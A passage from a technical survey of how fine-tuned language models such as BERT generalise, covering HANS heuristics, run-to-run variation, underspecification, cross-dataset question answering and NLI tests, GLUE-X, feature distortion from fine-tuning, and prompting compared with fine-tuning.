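Min and colleagues looked for a test to distinguish the two hypotheses. If BERT lacked the grammar, it would need many examples of each construction, and learning one would not help with the others. If it had the grammar but wasn't using it, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several.

They made new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences. One pair has the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled these pairs as non-entailed and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of them to the training data. The labels were somewhat noisy because swapping the subject and object sometimes preserves the meaning. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

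Average accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training data. The largest set also improved accuracy on other constructions, from 33% to 83% on the relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on the prepositional phrases. Accuracy over all the exceptions to lexical overlap rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words had no such effect.

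This strongly supports the missed connection hypothesis, at least for word order in simple active sentences. Passives were again an exception, with only 13% accuracy after the largest addition. Min and colleagues think BERT's pretraining may have taught it too little about passives for a small amount of added data to help.

The added pairs also made BERT worse at the overlap items where "entailment" is correct, so some of the gain may come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. Gains on the other two heuristics were smaller. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) gives the overall HANS score as 65% with the added pairs, compared with 57% for ordinary fine-tuning.

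### A hundred runs of the same training

The 0% on subject-object swaps came from one fine-tuned model. To see whether repeating the training would give the same result, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

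| Test items | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development section | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Exceptions to lexical overlap, all | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject-object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| – nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Exceptions to the subsequence heuristic | 1 | 5 | 14 |
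| Exceptions to the constituent heuristic | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The MNLI scores all fell within 1.2 points of one another, while scores on the swaps ranged over 66 points. A typical run got about a fifth of the swaps right, and the best got two thirds. The original model, which scored 0%, was at the very bottom of the range, so its score on swaps doesn't hold for BERT in general.

The broader finding still holds, since none of the hundred models did well on the exceptions as a whole. The best score for subsequences was 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Random variation in training affected how badly a model handled word order, but all hundred models had a problem with the heuristics.

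On MNLI the models also tended to agree on individual items. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the development items. All 100 models got 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and another 526 wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen note that some of these 526 gold labels are questionable. For example, one item is labeled "entailment" although its premise gives a figure for empty hospital beds and its hypothesis attributes that figure to a report the premise doesn't mention.

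McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the variation to the many settings of the weights that give about the same low error on MNLI. Which of these a run reaches depends on its initial weights and the order of the training examples. They contrast this with children, who hear very different samples of a language and still arrive at much the same grammar. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases toward certain rules, or training data that covers more constructions.

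### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, place this result in a more general framework. Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from. The risk of a trained model f is its expected error on new examples from P:

R(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) drawn from P

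A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same, nearly minimal risk R(f). An ordinary test set only estimates R(f), so it cannot distinguish between these models, even though they may behave very differently on examples from other distributions.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, in which a shortcut improves the score on ordinary test data. One of their examples is a system for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs in which doctors had marked suspicious lesions with ink. The ink carries information about the doctors' judgement that may not be visible in the lesion, so the best model for those photographs would use the ink. In such cases, every well-trained model would probably share the defect.

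Word overlap in MNLI fits underspecification better. A model can handle word order correctly without losing accuracy on MNLI, as the models trained on additional HANS-style data did. The variation between runs also supports this explanation. The exceptions to the subsequence heuristic fit it less neatly, because all 100 models failed on them. Added data fixed that failure too without lowering the MNLI score, so a conflict with MNLI accuracy is probably not the cause. More likely, ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI very rarely leads to the correct rule for these sentences.

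McCoy, Min and Linzen had started every run from the same pretrained weights, and guessed that repeating the pretraining might increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the larger BERT from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's matched section. Their HANS scores varied between fine-tuning runs of the same copy and between copies.

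The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), where 1 means that both tests rank the models identically and 0 means no relationship. A team that trained several models and kept the one with the best MNLI score would therefore have been little or no more likely to get one that did well on HANS than by choosing at random. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on a test like HANS describes one trained model, and that comparing designs or training methods requires several runs of each.

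### Two groups among the hundred models

The hundred models of McCoy, Min and Linzen are public, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used them to study how the runs had diverged. They took two fine-tuned models with weights θA and θB and built a series of intermediate models by mixing the weights:

θ(α) = α × θA + (1 − α) × θB, for values of α from 0 to 1

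They then measured the error of each intermediate model on MNLI. If the error stays low from one model to the other, the two lie in the same "basin", a connected region of weight settings that work well. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues started with the five models that did best on the exceptions to lexical overlap and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but the error tended to rise on paths between the two groups. Sorting all the models by the size of these rises produced two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words.

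Models that did well on the exceptions to the constituent heuristic tended to be in the smaller cluster, which relied on word overlap, so the clusters do not simply divide good models from bad ones. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as having its own heuristics, based on grammatical units. That description also fits the low HANS scores of even the best runs.

The sorting used only MNLI data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that comparing the models' internal activity on MNLI sentences also separates the two kinds. Ordinary data can therefore reveal that models with similar accuracy work differently, but a test like HANS is needed to show how the difference affects their answers.

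Juneja and colleagues tested whether longer training moves the weaker models into the better group. They used QQP, the GLUE task about whether two questions mean the same, where they had found similar clusters. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly settled there. Min, Yang and Wein, however, note that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes over the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score. The two results concern different datasets, and an average can rise even if some models never improve.

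### Later results on HANS

Fine-tuned BERT still fails in the same way when researchers repeat the experiment with current software. In ten runs by Min, Yang and Wein, it averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS items. *UNMASK* (2026) reports almost the same overall scores, with 9.5% on the exceptions to lexical overlap. A method that automatically searches for shortcuts and trains BERT to rely on them less raised that figure to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point, but the result was unstable, with a spread of ±18.9 points over three runs.

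Larger models do better when prompted, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Min, Yang and Wein asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, whether each HANS hypothesis followed from its premise. It got 82% right, whether the prompt contained no examples or five. That is above the crowdworkers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. Min, Yang and Wein also quote an earlier result of 75% for GPT-3.5.

Some of GPT-4o's errors on HANS were false "entailment" answers, the kind the heuristics produce. When Min, Yang and Wein added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model answered "no" to 1,759 more HANS items, and its accuracy rose to 87%. A gain that large implies that well over a thousand of its roughly 5,400 original errors were of this kind. But the addition made GPT-4o more inclined to answer "no" in general, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%, so the addition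 was not a real remedy.

Larger models seem to do better on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and other NLI datasets. The models generally did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, and larger ones scored higher. Contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement, since Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS items in the pretraining text of two models they trained themselves. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has only about a billion weights, scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), about the same as BERT.

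## Testing fine-tuned models on other datasets for the same task

Researchers built HANS and the balanced argument data to make particular shortcuts fail, and few users will ask a system whether "the judge called the lawyer" implies that the lawyer called the judge. A low score on such artificial examples doesn't show how much the model's score would drop on ordinary text that someone else collected for the same task. Cross-dataset tests measure that drop by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it, without further training, on another with the same kind of question and answer.

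### From one set of reading questions to another

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has nearly 90,000 training questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a run of words from the passage. The usual score is F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps in words with a reference answer, so a partly right answer gets partial credit.

*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* fine-tuned the smaller BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other question-answering datasets. It also trained a second BERT on all five datasets together with MNLI and SNLI.

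| Test dataset | What the questions are like | F1, trained on SQuAD only | F1, trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowdworkers' questions about a Wikipedia passage | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| QA-SRL | questions about the role each phrase plays in a sentence | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QuAC | a student's questions to a teacher about an article | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-ZRE | requests for one fact about a named thing | 55.3 | 88.2 |
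| TriviaQA | trivia enthusiasts' questions, with web pages found afterwards | 35.6 | 72.5 |

The last column helps to show whether a score is low because the dataset is hard or because the model was trained only on SQuAD. QuAC is hard for BERT even with QuAC examples in the training data, so most of the shortfall there has little to do with the move from SQuAD. On TriviaQA and QA-ZRE, the same network could score more than 30 points higher with examples from those datasets in its training data, so training on SQuAD alone had not taught it to answer questions in general.

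Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that these comparisons have a weakness because the datasets differ in many respects at once, including the source of the text, the method of writing questions and the workers who wrote them. Some datasets are also harder for people, whose F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a similar dataset about news stories.

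### Changing only the source of the text

Miller and colleagues therefore repeated SQuAD's collection procedure as closely as they could, with the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay. They collected questions about new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models on these questions.

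For the human scores, graduate students and postdocs from the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set. Each had first practised on 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the gold answers. This baseline is stronger than most, and the practice gave people some of the familiarity with SQuAD's conventions that a model gets from fine-tuning.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
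|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet (2019) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT, larger version | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, an older network | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

XLNet, the best of the models, matched people on SQuAD and came within 0.1 points of them on new questions about Wikipedia, but it was more than ten points behind on Amazon reviews. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. People lost nearly as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Amazon ones, so the change of source seems to have made almost no difference to their scores.

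Miller and colleagues checked whether the new questions were harder by the measures that SQuAD's makers had used, such as the type of answer and the reasoning required. These differences explained little of the drop in the models' scores. Models with higher SQuAD scores also did better on the new sets, and an extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on the Amazon set. Although SQuAD scores ranked the models well, they were a poor guide to how the models compared with people.

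BERT lost 12 points on Amazon reviews, much less than the 51-point drop from SQuAD to TriviaQA in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different versions of BERT, but the large difference between the two losses suggests that much of the TriviaQA loss comes from the style of the questions, the form of the evidence and the conventions for answers.

### Pretrained models and their predecessors

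Pretraining reduced such losses considerably. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and its relatives with older networks on seven datasets. They paired two sets of film reviews with each other: SST-2, which has short excerpts by critics, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by the public. They divided the other five by information that came with the data:

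- Yelp restaurant reviews, by type of food
- Amazon reviews, by type of product
- STS-B sentence pairs, by source (news or captions)
- ReCoRD questions, by newspaper or broadcaster (Daily Mail or CNN)
- MNLI pairs, by genre

On sentence similarity, the performance of an LSTM, a common older type of network, fell by more than 35% when the test sentences came from a different source than the training sentences, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The smaller BERT, trained only on MNLI's telephone conversations, was 81.4% accurate on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

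Larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a more compact relative, lost at least as much performance on other datasets as smaller ones. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, was less robust than the original. RoBERTa did better than the larger version of BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion word pieces, while GloVe, an older method that did worse, used about 840 billion.

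Many of these shifts are mild. Someone who can tell whether a review of an Italian restaurant is positive or negative needs to learn very little to do the same for a Japanese restaurant. The MNLI genres differ in subject matter but share a collection procedure, so BERT's steady scores on them don't conflict with its failures on HANS.

### GLUE-X

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison with people on the GLUE tasks. They used eight of the nine tasks, leaving out WNLI because it has too little data. For each task, they kept GLUE's training data and replaced the test data with other datasets that use the same labels. They adjusted the training settings on GLUE's own validation data, so the models had no access to the new datasets before the test.

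The benchmark's main results cover 19 fine-tuned models, released between 2018 and 2020, with 12 million to 774 million weights. An appendix adds two prompted GPT models. ELECTRA-large, a Google model about the size of the larger BERT, had the highest average.

Yang and colleagues hired annotators through a crowdsourcing company to obtain the human scores. The annotators read brief instructions and a few examples from the GLUE dataset, then labelled items from the replacement datasets, so like the models, they had to move from one dataset to another. They labelled 1,000 items from each dataset, with ten people per item for SICK and two for the rest. Average agreement was 0.864.

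| Training data | Test data | People | ELECTRA-large | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart | 92.4 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched section, SNLI, SICK | 84.1 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| QNLI | NewsQA, converted to the QNLI format | 81.1 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 83.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter paraphrases | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
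| QQP | MRPC, Twitter paraphrases | 85.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| STS-B | SICK | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| CoLA | questions from school English exams | 59.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Average | | 81.3 | 74.6 | |

On GLUE's own validation data, ELECTRA-large averaged 89.2, above the published human score of 87.1. On the replacement data it averaged 74.6, while people averaged 81.3. No other model tested came closer to the human score on the replacement data, although more than 20 single models on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the human baseline by then. Models lost about 20% of their score on average. Yang and colleagues report that people lost 6.65%, measured from a baseline of 87.10. That baseline matches the published GLUE score, so it probably comes from different annotators and includes WNLI. The 6.7-point gap between ELECTRA-large and people on the replacement data does not depend on that baseline.

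CoLA and MRPC together account for two thirds of the gap, and on three tasks at least one model outscored people. Yang and colleagues note that they were still adjusting the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP. People lead ELECTRA-large by an average of 5.2 points when those three tasks are excluded, and by 1.2 points when CoLA is excluded too.

The choice of test data for CoLA therefore matters. Yang and colleagues made theirs by filling in multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams with either a right or a wrong answer. One of their unacceptable items reads "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The error is that "Yes" doesn't fit with "there isn't", so a model trained to judge whether single sentences are grammatical is being tested on a somewhat different task.

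The paraphrase tasks raise a related problem. Annotators have to decide how close two texts must be to count as having the same meaning, and they may apply different standards to news sentences and Quora questions. A model that has learned one dataset's standard from thousands of examples may therefore do worse on another dataset, whereas people who have seen only a few examples are less attached to a particular standard. This probably explains some of the models' drop in performance on GLUE-X, and that part of the drop would not indicate that they understand the sentences less well.

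As in the earlier experiments, size did not determine how well a model did. ALBERT-base, with 12 million weights, averaged 65.3, compared with 64.1 for the smaller BERT and 65.8 for the larger. The smallest T5 lost 18.6% of its GLUE score, and the largest, with twelve times as many weights, lost 17.0%. Models that scored higher on GLUE usually scored higher on the replacement data too, but for MRPC they tended to score lower.

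### Larger and later models

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined which of these tests are still difficult for larger models. They collected 101 pairings of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion weights. For 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test set and no more than three points lower on the other dataset. Gupta and colleagues advise against continuing to use those pairings to study robustness.

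Scores still fell more on paraphrase tasks in almost every pairing. This fits the pattern in GLUE-X, where models transferred well on sentiment and badly on paraphrase. No reading comprehension model scored above 90 F1 on both its own test set and other datasets.

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, each with between one and two billion parameters, that were fine-tuned for tasks on Italian medical text. On six datasets excluded from training, the fine-tuned models outperformed the originals, but by much less than on the datasets used for training. They also scored lower than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had only four examples in its prompt.

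### How fine-tuning can distort features

Cues in the training data are one possible reason for these losses. Another is the fine-tuning procedure itself, which starts with a pretrained network and an output layer of random weights and changes both at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network simple enough for exact mathematics. It has two layers and no non-linear steps:

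f(x) = v · Bx

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. The matrix B turns it into a shorter list of features, and the output weights v combine the features into an answer. Pretraining supplies B. Training on an example with input x and correct answer y changes B by an amount proportional to:

(y − f(x)) × v × xᵀ

Every change to B is therefore a multiple of a training input. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, it represents a kind of variation that is absent from the training data. In that case xᵀu is zero for every training example, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features for u. It does change the features for the training inputs, and v adapts to those changes. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

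In a small invented example, the input has two coordinates, the correct answer is 15x₁ + 15x₂, and pretraining has produced a single feature, 4x₁ + 4x₂. Multiplying this feature by 3.75 always gives the correct answer. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. The output weight v starts at zero.

| What the researcher trains | Feature afterwards | v | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| output weight only | 4x₁ + 4x₂ | 3.75 | 15x₁ + 15x₂ |
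| everything at once | 5x₁ + 4x₂ | 3 | 15x₁ + 12x₂ |

Both versions fit the training data perfectly. In the second, the coefficient of x₁ in the feature grew from 4 to 5, so an output weight v of 3 was enough. (With very small training steps, the square of that coefficient minus v² stays at 16, which determines the final values of both.) The coefficient of x₂ did not grow, so an input that varies only in x₂ gets an answer 20% too low. Stopping the training early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 3 and never reaches the 3.75 that x₂ needs.

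Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the pretrained features are perfect and the test inputs vary in directions missing from the training data. Then, apart from special alignments, training only the output layer leads to no error on those inputs, while ordinary fine-tuning has some error at every stage. The guaranteed minimum error grows with the distance between the starting output weights and the correct ones. If the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on in-distribution data because it can correct them.

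### Training the output layer first

The analysis suggests a remedy in two stages: training only the output layer while the rest of the network is frozen, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the invented example, v would already be 3.75 when the second stage began, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues ran ten tests of how fine-tuned image models perform on other data for the same task. In one, a network learned to classify land use from satellite pictures of North America and was then tested on pictures of Africa and Europe.

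| Training method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The two-stage method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten out-of-distribution tests, but the evidence for the mechanism behind it is less clear. On one image dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution pictures by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less, whereas under the linear theory features in directions missing from the training data should not move at all.

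Yang and colleagues tested the two-stage method on text, using RoBERTa-base and MNLI. Training only the output layer gave low accuracy on both MNLI and the other datasets, unlike in the image experiments. The two-stage method did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the other datasets. The researchers suggest that frozen features are less adequate for language tasks. The theory's assumption of good features fails here because no simple combination of RoBERTa's pretrained features separates entailment from contradiction well. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the features, so preserving them matters less.

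That result came from one model on one task. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that, in language models, linear probing followed by fine-tuning also changed features less than ordinary fine-tuning and gave better out-of-distribution accuracy on sentiment data. Feature distortion may well contribute to the accuracy losses on text, but the GLUE-X result suggests that preventing it recovers only a small part of them.

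### Whether another dataset reveals shortcuts

Researchers often treat a good score on a second dataset as evidence that a model does not rely on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with ten models fine-tuned on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the team trained the other five.

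They looked at five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or the first name in the passage when the question starts with "who". For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it solves and those it doesn't, and measured the relative drop in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by this drop and, separately, by their scores on five other datasets. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

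τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the ranking by shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Ten models form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means that about four pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings, and 0.09 means that about 20 are. Natural Questions was therefore hardly better than chance for identifying which of two models relied less on shortcuts. The ordinary SQuAD test was much better, and only slightly worse than the three best datasets from elsewhere.

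One explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each of the other datasets and found that the models used the same shortcuts. The average drop was about 15% after training on TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA, compared with 3% after SQuAD. If a shortcut works as often on the second dataset as on the first, relying on it doesn't lower a model's score on the second. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA, because the team measured every drop on SQuAD questions, which were unfamiliar to them. Shared shortcuts can't be the full explanation, since TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training and the best for ranking.

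The average drop among the ten SQuAD models ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%. Yet the model with the smallest drop, a version of ELECTRA-large, gave exactly the gold answer to 89% of SQuAD questions and only 48% of TriviaQA questions. The five shortcuts are far too weak to account for that difference. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only known shortcuts, so others may contribute, but much of the loss could equally come from differences in format and answer conventions. The size of a model's loss on another dataset is therefore weak evidence of whether it relies on shortcuts.

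### Whether one such test predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined the further assumption that a model which does well on one out-of-distribution dataset will do well on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with between 2.7 and 32 billion weights on at most 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets. They removed the neutral items, so guessing scores 50%.

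The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI, 86.0% on MNLI and 76.8% on SciTail. It scored only 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs have similar words but often different meanings. Testing on MNLI alone would have suggested that the model generalised well.

Scores on different datasets tend to rise together simply because a model gets better at the task during training. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by saving each model at many points (checkpoints) during fine-tuning. For each checkpoint, they predicted the score on dataset d from the in-distribution score and calculated the remainder:

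remainder(d) = actual score on d − score on d predicted from the in-distribution score

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of datasets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one dataset, it tends to do better than expected on the other. They found no stable pattern, since the same two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were also no stronger for larger models.

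This finding concerns fluctuations within a training run, so it doesn't rule out that some models are better than others on every dataset. The largest OLMo 2, trained on SNLI, beat every OPT model on five of the seven datasets, including HANS and PAWS, but scored 16 points lower than the largest OPT on SciTail. These models also differ from a BERT trained on all of MNLI because their training sets were very small. There is good evidence that showing a model generalises requires testing it on several datasets, chosen to differ from the training data in different ways.

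Choosing these datasets is harder for models whose pretraining covered much of the web. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that "out-of-distribution" is less clearly defined for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because no one has a good model of how natural language is distributed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models fine-tuned on MNLI were about as accurate across genres as within a genre. The researchers suspected contamination in some of the better models, such as Qwen 2.5 7B. Boglioni and colleagues checked their models for contamination, mostly without a conclusive result. Contamination usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on a model's success on a supposedly new dataset than on its failure.

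## Prompting instead of fine-tuning: does the reliance on cues go away?

Most of the models that failed on HANS and on the balanced argument items were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may teach a model to use a cue, in which case prompting the same model should avoid the problem, and a different way of training might also fix it. Or the dataset may let any model, fine-tuned or prompted, score well by using a cue, and fixing that requires a different test.

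### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on SuperGLUE with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. It averaged 71.8, slightly above the published score for the larger version of BERT, which had been fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples across the eight tasks. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives one of them.

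| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | BERT, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned systems on COPA and ReCoRD. On WiC it did no better than guessing, and rephrasing the task didn't help. Brown and colleagues noted that WiC, RTE and CB all involve comparing two short texts, and suggested that GPT-3 was weak at this. It also did poorly on ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to mislead models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, the level of guessing, while the full version closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned result on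 the third part of ANLI. Later prompted models do much better, averaging between 51% and 78% on ANLI in tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in November 2026.

The SuperGLUE comparison can't show whether prompting stops a model from relying on cues, because GPT-3 and BERT differed in size, pretraining text and number of task examples. Brown and colleagues expected a prompt with only an instruction to avoid spurious correlations, unless these were very widespread in the pretraining text.

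### Tuning and prompting at the same size

Other early comparisons had the same weakness. A 2023 study by Si and colleagues found that prompted GPT-3 did better out of distribution than fine-tuned RoBERTa, but GPT-3 was 500 times larger. Later that year, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, compared the two methods on the same models, using seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text.

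Each model got 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, either in its prompt or as training data that it went through 40 times. The researchers trained the model to continue the text with "Yes" or "No" instead of adding a new output layer. They left out neutral items and repeated everything with ten different samples of examples. The out-of-distribution test was the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned minus prompted on HANS, RTE examples (points) | Same, MNLI examples (points) |
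|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | 125 million | −11 | −7 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |

The first row, like the earlier comparisons, favours prompting. When the models are the same size, prompting has almost no advantage at 30 billion weights, and fine-tuning is clearly better at 13 and 6.7 billion. The two methods had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI and RTE items. With MNLI examples in the prompt, only the largest model did well on HANS, and only in four of its ten runs.

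For the table, Mosbach and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and kept the version that did best on ordinary data. When they kept the version that did best on HANS, smaller models also did well. Their conclusion that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion weights seems to depend on this second method, since the table doesn't show that advantage. Choosing a model by its score on the test set is normally unfair, but here 50 HANS items were enough to tell the good versions from the bad ones, so a team with a few dozen out-of-distribution examples could do the same.

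The small number of training examples also limits what the experiment can show. Only about 0.6% of MNLI pairs have full word overlap, so about one in ten random samples of 16 would include one. These models therefore had far less chance to learn the overlap shortcut than a BERT trained on all 393,000 pairs. The results are good evidence that changing a model's weights doesn't in itself make it rely on word overlap, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on a large, narrow dataset. Raising the number of examples to 128 did, however, improve the larger models' HANS scores.

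### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

In practice, people often have to choose between a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three others for out-of-distribution tests. One of the prompted models was text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3, which got examples from the training dataset in its prompt. The small fine-tuned models beat text-davinci-003 on all five in-distribution tests but lost to it on nine of the 15 out-of-distribution tests.

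The NLI results show both patterns. ContractNLI uses legal contracts as premises, and GPT-3 generated the pairs in WANLI.

| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI (%) | ContractNLI (%) | WANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on MNLI | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| T5 with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on MNLI | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted with MNLI examples | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 |

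Size again explains part of the difference, since the larger T5 scored ten points higher on ANLI than the smaller one after training on the same data. The choice of datasets also put the small models at a disadvantage, because Yuan and colleagues wanted difficult tests and so favoured datasets on which the small fine-tuned model lost the most accuracy. They also warn that the prompted models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

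They varied the size of the fine-tuned models and the amount of training, and found that as accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. Their explanation is that a model of middling ability gets better at detecting word overlap and similar cues, while a more capable one learns to ignore them. However, all the ANLI scores were between about 28% and 38%, so even the best of these models had learned little that carried over to ANLI.

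### The same information in the weights or in the prompt

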